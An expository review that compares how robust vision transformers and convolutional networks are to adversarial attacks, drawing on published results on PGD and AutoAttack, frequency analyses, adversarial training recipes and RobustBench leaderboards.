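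In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues instead compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50 under matched training. According to Mondal and Jagtap, the CNN could then equal or beat the transformer under strong gradient attacks such as PGD. Zhang and colleagues likewise summarise the result as showing that transformers are not inherently more robust. At a larger perturbation budget, even extensive pre-training does not protect a transformer. In *Robustness Tokens* (2025), Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy attacked eight versions of DINOv2, a widely used pre-trained transformer, with 30 steps of PGD at $8/255$. The models' ImageNet accuracy fell from 79–87% to below 1%.

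Shao and colleagues also report better *certified* robustness for transformers, meaning robustness that a statistical argument guarantees against every attack within an $\ell_2$ radius. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, removes most of it with a second network, and takes the classifier's most common prediction. At a radius of 0.1, certified accuracy was 59.4% for ViT-S/16 and 45.8% for ResNet-50. But the transformer was already 17 percentage points more accurate on the denoised images before any attack, and Shao and colleagues found the denoiser harder to train for ResNets. The gap in certified accuracy may therefore reflect better handling of leftover noise rather than greater resistance to attack.

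### Unusual images are a different test

Bai and colleagues did find a clear advantage for transformers on *out-of-distribution* images, which differ from the training images but contain no adversarial changes. DeiT outperformed ResNet on ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs), ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions) and Stylized-ImageNet (objects with altered textures). A smaller DeiT with about 10 million parameters also beat a ResNet-18 with about 12 million, and DeiT-S matched or beat a ResNet-101 nearly twice its size. According to Zhang and colleagues, Bai and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to self-attention.

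One of these datasets, ImageNet-A, is biased against ResNets because it consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ResNets also did worse on the other two, which were not selected this way. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) repeated the comparison and also tested ResNets with depth-wise convolutions, which filter each feature channel separately. The modified ResNets were about as accurate as DeiT-S on clean images but still less robust on unusual ones.

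These results don't show how a network responds to an attack. A random corruption is not chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses, so a classifier can withstand heavy fog or blur and still fail after a much smaller deliberate change.

### What attacks exploit in each kind of network

Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. To find out which frequencies reduce accuracy most, Shao and colleagues attacked each network with PGD and then kept only some of the perturbation's frequencies. At a budget of 0.01, the high-frequency part alone reduced ResNet-50 to 3.3% accuracy but ViT-B/16 only to 33.4%. The low-frequency part affected both similarly, reducing ResNet-50 to 59.0% and ViT-B/16 to 55.8%. Adding convolutional layers before the transformer made it more accurate on clean images but more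 sensitive to the high-frequency part.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered whole images instead of perturbations. They attacked CIFAR-10 images at $8/255$, removed all frequencies above a cutoff, and gradually raised the cutoff. When only the lowest frequencies remained, CNNs did about equally well on attacked and clean images. Their accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% as the cutoff rose, then fell to zero. At low frequencies, transformers did 10 to 20 points worse on attacked images than on clean ones, and their accuracy on attacked images also ended at zero.

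In both experiments, attacks on CNNs worked mainly through middle and high frequencies, whereas attacks on transformers also used low ones. This difference doesn't make either network harder to attack at that budget. Filtering out high frequencies would be a poor defence for a CNN, because an attacker who knew about the filter could put the whole perturbation into the remaining frequencies. Mondal and Jagtap report that transformers lost much more accuracy than CNNs when Kim and colleagues attacked the *phase* of the waves, which determines where they line up to form shapes.

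*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) measured how much different networks rely on each part of the spectrum. Transformers relied more than most CNNs on features the paper classifies as robust, but EfficientNet, a CNN, was comparable to the transformers. The number of parameters did not predict robustness.

If the networks rely on different features, an attack designed for one may not work on the other. Shao and colleagues found that one-step perturbations made for CNNs rarely fooled transformers, while those made for transformers worked better on CNNs. Mondal and Jagtap report that Mahmood and colleagues found weak transfer in both directions, and that a combination of the two kinds of network resisted attackers who could not see its weights. This protection does not extend to attackers with full access, who can use the gradients of both networks at once. Later research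 has also produced attacks designed to transfer between architectures.

Some attacks target features that only transformers have. A patch-wise attack changes a few patches by a large amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. An attention-directed attack also tries to make other patches attend to the altered ones. In a typical vision transformer with 197 tokens, equal attention gives each token a weight of about 0.5%. If the attacker raises one token's score by 5, its weight in that attention layer becomes 43%. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) cites several attacks that use attention or token gradients, some of them meant to transfer to other networks. Ordinary PGD can also exploit attention, because its gradients pass through the attention weights. A patch-wise attack differs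 mainly in its budget, which limits the number of altered patches rather than the change to each pixel. Robustness under one budget therefore doesn't imply robustness under the other.

### Twenty architectures with the same adversarial training

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10. They used the same optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs for each, and trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of $8/255$. They tested the networks on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 1.5, and $\ell_1$ attacks with a budget of 40, which can change a few pixels drastically. The last column of the table below counts an image as correct only if the network withstands every attack.

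| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, $\ell_2$ | PGD, $\ell_1$ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 (transformer), 4-pixel patches | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| PVTv2, 1-pixel patches | 87.5% | 46.6% | 23.5% | 24.8% | 21.1% |
| ViT (transformer) | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| CvT (transformer with convolutions) | 73.8% | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
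| VGG (CNN) | 84.3% | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| ResNet (CNN) | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |

ResNet beat ViT by more than 7 points on the type of attack used in training, but ViT was much better on the other two types. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers generalise better across attacks, while CNNs "overfit" to the one they trained on. "Overfit" here means fitting the type of attack too closely, not the training images. Liu and colleagues also say that their networks did not suffer from robust overfitting, so the experiment does not compare how well the two kinds of network generalise after fitting every attacked training image.

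The pattern does not strictly follow the split between transformers and CNNs. CvT did worst of all 20 networks on the combined test, and VGG beat several transformers. Changing only the patch size moved PVTv2 most of the way from the typical transformer result to ResNet's. With one-pixel patches, its clean accuracy was almost the same as ResNet's and its AutoAttack accuracy was slightly higher, but it lost much of its resistance to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. Smaller patches also made ViT less resistant to these attacks, but did not improve its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy as consistently.

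The scores for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks may also be too high, because they come from PGD alone. At the smallest budget in Shao and colleagues' tests, Swin-S kept 40.0% accuracy under PGD but only 7.9% under AutoAttack. If PGD misses more adversarial examples on transformers than on CNNs, the transformers' advantage here would be smaller than it appears.

Liu and colleagues' most direct test of attention used CoAtNet, a network with four stages, of which the last three can use either attention or convolution. With attention in all three, it scored 37.3% under AutoAttack and 30.3% on the combined test. With convolution throughout, it scored 35.6% and 27.6%. Attention helped by 2 to 3 points. But the all-convolutional version did almost twice as well as ResNet on the combined test, so most of CoAtNet's advantage over ResNet must come from something other than attention. Adding attention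 also didn't always help, since a version with one attention stage did slightly worse than the version with none.

Their explanation for the transformers' results is that attention makes the weights *sparse*, with most values close to zero. For a linear classifier with weights of bounded size, they use a bound in which the cost of adversarial training includes a term of order

$$\frac{\tau\, d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n},$$

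where the bound on the weights is in the $\ell_p$ norm. At $p=1$, which favours sparse weights, the dependence on the input dimension $d$ disappears.

The measurements only partly support this. Liu and colleagues call a weight small if it is below 1% of the largest weight in the network. By this measure, 65% of the weights are small in ViT, 63% in PVTv2, 41% in CoAtNet and 15% in ResNet. But the share is 12% in VGG, which did far better than ResNet on the combined test, and 21% in CvT, which did worse. Penalising large weights in ResNet to make it sparser improved the combined score by only about 2 points. On the full ImageNet dataset, where ViT and ResNet were about equally sparse, ViT still led by 24.8% to 20.1%.

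### How recipes change the comparison on ImageNet

Adversarial training can be harder to make work for transformers. Mondal and Jagtap report that Bai and colleagues needed careful warm-up and augmentation to keep it from collapsing. Liu and colleagues used only standard augmentation on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, because stronger augmentation had made adversarially trained transformers converge badly. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training does not necessarily make transformers more robust than CNNs, and proposed training strategies specifically for transformers.

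Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, adversarially trained both kinds of network on ImageNet and attacked them with AutoAttack at $4/255$. Their best transformer, Swin-B, reached 47.4% robust accuracy. ViT-S/16 reached 39.2%, compared with 34.9% for ResNet-50. The five most robust models in their table were all transformers.

However, the two kinds of network were trained differently. The CNNs trained for 90 epochs with simple cropping and flipping. The transformers' basic recipe used 300 epochs, stronger augmentation, label smoothing and averaged weights, although Mao and colleagues removed some of the augmentation for adversarial training. Label smoothing and weight averaging both reduce robust overfitting in CNNs, so they could explain part of the transformers' lead.

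An earlier ViT-S/16 in the same table, apparently from Bai and colleagues' comparison, scored 35.5%. The better training recipe therefore added 3.7 points without a change in architecture, close to the 4.3-point gap between the newer ViT-S/16 and ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B3, a CNN, reached 41.7% even with the shorter training, more than either ViT-S/16.

### The most robust published models

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, collect robust models and rank them by accuracy under AutoAttack or stronger attacks. The newest entries in the downloadable collection date from 2024, and the full leaderboard includes some additional models. These are the leaders for $\ell_\infty$ attacks:

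| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $8/255$ | WideResNet-94-16 (CNN) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, $8/255$ | XCiT-L12 (best transformer) | 91.73% | 57.58% |
| ImageNet, $4/255$ | Swin-L (transformer) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, $4/255$ | ConvNeXt-L (best single CNN) | 78.02% | 58.48% |

The 16-point gap on CIFAR-10 does not show how a transformer would do with the same training data as a CNN. The CIFAR-10 collection contains only three transformers, all from one paper published in 2022. CNNs have since improved a great deal, partly because of artificially generated training images. Without additional images, WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14%, slightly less than XCiT-L12, but it later reached 70.69% with images from an improved generator.

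On ImageNet, two papers trained transformers and modern CNNs of similar size. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared Swin with ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows its large filters and patch-like first layer from transformers. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared ViT with ConvNeXt and gave both a few convolutional layers at the start in place of the usual patch-cutting step. The robust accuracies come from RobustBench:

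| Transformer | CNN | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, 59.56% | ConvNeXt-L, 58.48% | 1.1 points |
| Swin-B, 56.16% | ConvNeXt-B, 55.82% | 0.3 points |
| ViT-B, 54.66% | ConvNeXt-B, 56.14% | −1.5 points |
| ViT-S, 48.08% | ConvNeXt-T, 49.46% | −1.4 points |

RobustBench uses 5,000 test images for ImageNet, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, and they do not consistently favour either kind of network. In these rankings, ConvNeXt is much closer to Swin than to ResNet, even though ConvNeXt and ResNet are both CNNs.

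### Which differences in training matter most

Other changes can have much larger effects than replacing convolution with attention. The table compares published AutoAttack results for models that are as similar as possible.

| What changed | Network and dataset | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Swin-B, ImageNet | 38.3% → 56.2% |
| Extra training images | WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 57.1% → 65.9% |
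| Patch width, 32 to 16 pixels | ViT-B, ImageNet | 37.4% → 43.0% |
| Model size | Swin-B to Swin-L, ImageNet | 56.2% → 59.6% |

The first row compares Mo and colleagues' Swin-B with the one from *A Comprehensive Study*. The two training procedures may differ in several ways, including pre-training, so the 18-point gap is the combined effect of those differences. Results for ViT-B vary by a similar amount, from 34.4% for Mo and colleagues to 43.0% in EasyRobust and 54.7% for Singh and colleagues, whose version also has the convolutional first layers.

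The effects of augmentation and pre-training are harder to isolate. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reached 66.6%. An earlier version with extra data, whose name doesn't mention CutMix, reached 65.9%, though other settings may have changed too. Shao and colleagues found no benefit from pre-training on clean images, but they tested only networks that had no adversarial training afterwards, so pre-training could still help networks that do.

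### Does attention help only against small attacks?

Zhang and colleagues' theorem predicts that adversarial training makes attention select the informative patch when the budget is small, but leaves attention nearly uniform when it is larger. Some of the results above resemble this pattern. In Shao and colleagues' tests, transformers led at a budget of 0.001 and lost their lead by 0.01. Transformers also did better than ResNets on ImageNet at $4/255$ and worse on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$.

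Neither comparison tests the prediction. Shao and colleagues varied the attack budget on networks that were already trained, whereas the theorem is about the budget during training. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments used different images, patch sizes and training recipes. Because $\|\mu\|$ is unknown for photographs, $4/255$ on one dataset need not be "smaller" in the theorem's sense than $8/255$ on the other. Liu and colleagues' CoAtNet experiment isolates the effect of attention fairly well, but at only one training budget. Repeating it at several training budgets would show whether the small advantage of attention grows as the budget shrinks.

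A model's robustness after ordinary training may not predict its robustness after adversarial training. Squeeze-and-excitation modules, a simpler form of attention, weight a CNN's feature channels rather than patches. Shao and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with these modules was more robust than the other ResNets after ordinary training, and took this as evidence that attention helps. But after adversarial training in EasyRobust, the modules lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 34.9% to 33.6%, and ResNet-101's from 41.0% to 37.2%.

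Direct measurements of attention would be better evidence. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier comparisons of transformers and CNNs do not analyse the role of attention in adversarial training. Islam and colleagues examined the internal vectors of a 12-layer ViT-B, but the model had ordinary rather than adversarial training. They attacked 500 ImageNet images to try to make the network's final representation of each match that of another image, and compared the vectors before and after. The vectors stayed similar in the first three layers, drifted apart in the middle ones and differed sharply in the last three. The fully connected blocks between attention layers changed earlier and more strongly than the attention blocks.

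Part of this pattern follows from the attack, which aimed to change the final representation. Islam and colleagues also recorded the output of each attention block, not its attention weights. That output is a weighted mixture of tokens, so it can change when either the weights or the tokens change. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether the attacker redirected attention.

The closest evidence from adversarial training concerns a numerical problem. According to Mondal and Jagtap, Jain and colleagues found that standard adversarial training can cause *underflow* (rounding to zero) in attention blocks, and responded by rescaling the attention scores during training. The same rounding can leave PGD without a gradient when a network is very confident.

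If the underflow arises in the softmax, some scores must be much larger than others, so attention would be highly focused, not uniform. Focused attention also has small gradients. In the earlier example with 16 patches, the gradient on the signal patch's score was 0.059 under equal weights, but it is only 0.001 once that patch has 99.9% of the weight. The focused attention that the theorem predicts under small budgets could therefore make PGD less effective even where adversarial examples exist, so a test of the prediction should include gradient-free attacks.

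No published study appears to have compared attention weights in full-size vision transformers after adversarial training at different budgets. Gao and colleagues measured attention entropy, but after fine-tuning on blur and noise. RobustBench distributes adversarially trained ViT, XCiT and Swin models, so a first study could record their attention weights on clean and attacked images without any new training. But RobustBench tests all its ImageNet models at the same budget, $4/255$, so finding the budget at which attention stops being selective would still require training the same transformer at several smaller and larger budgets.
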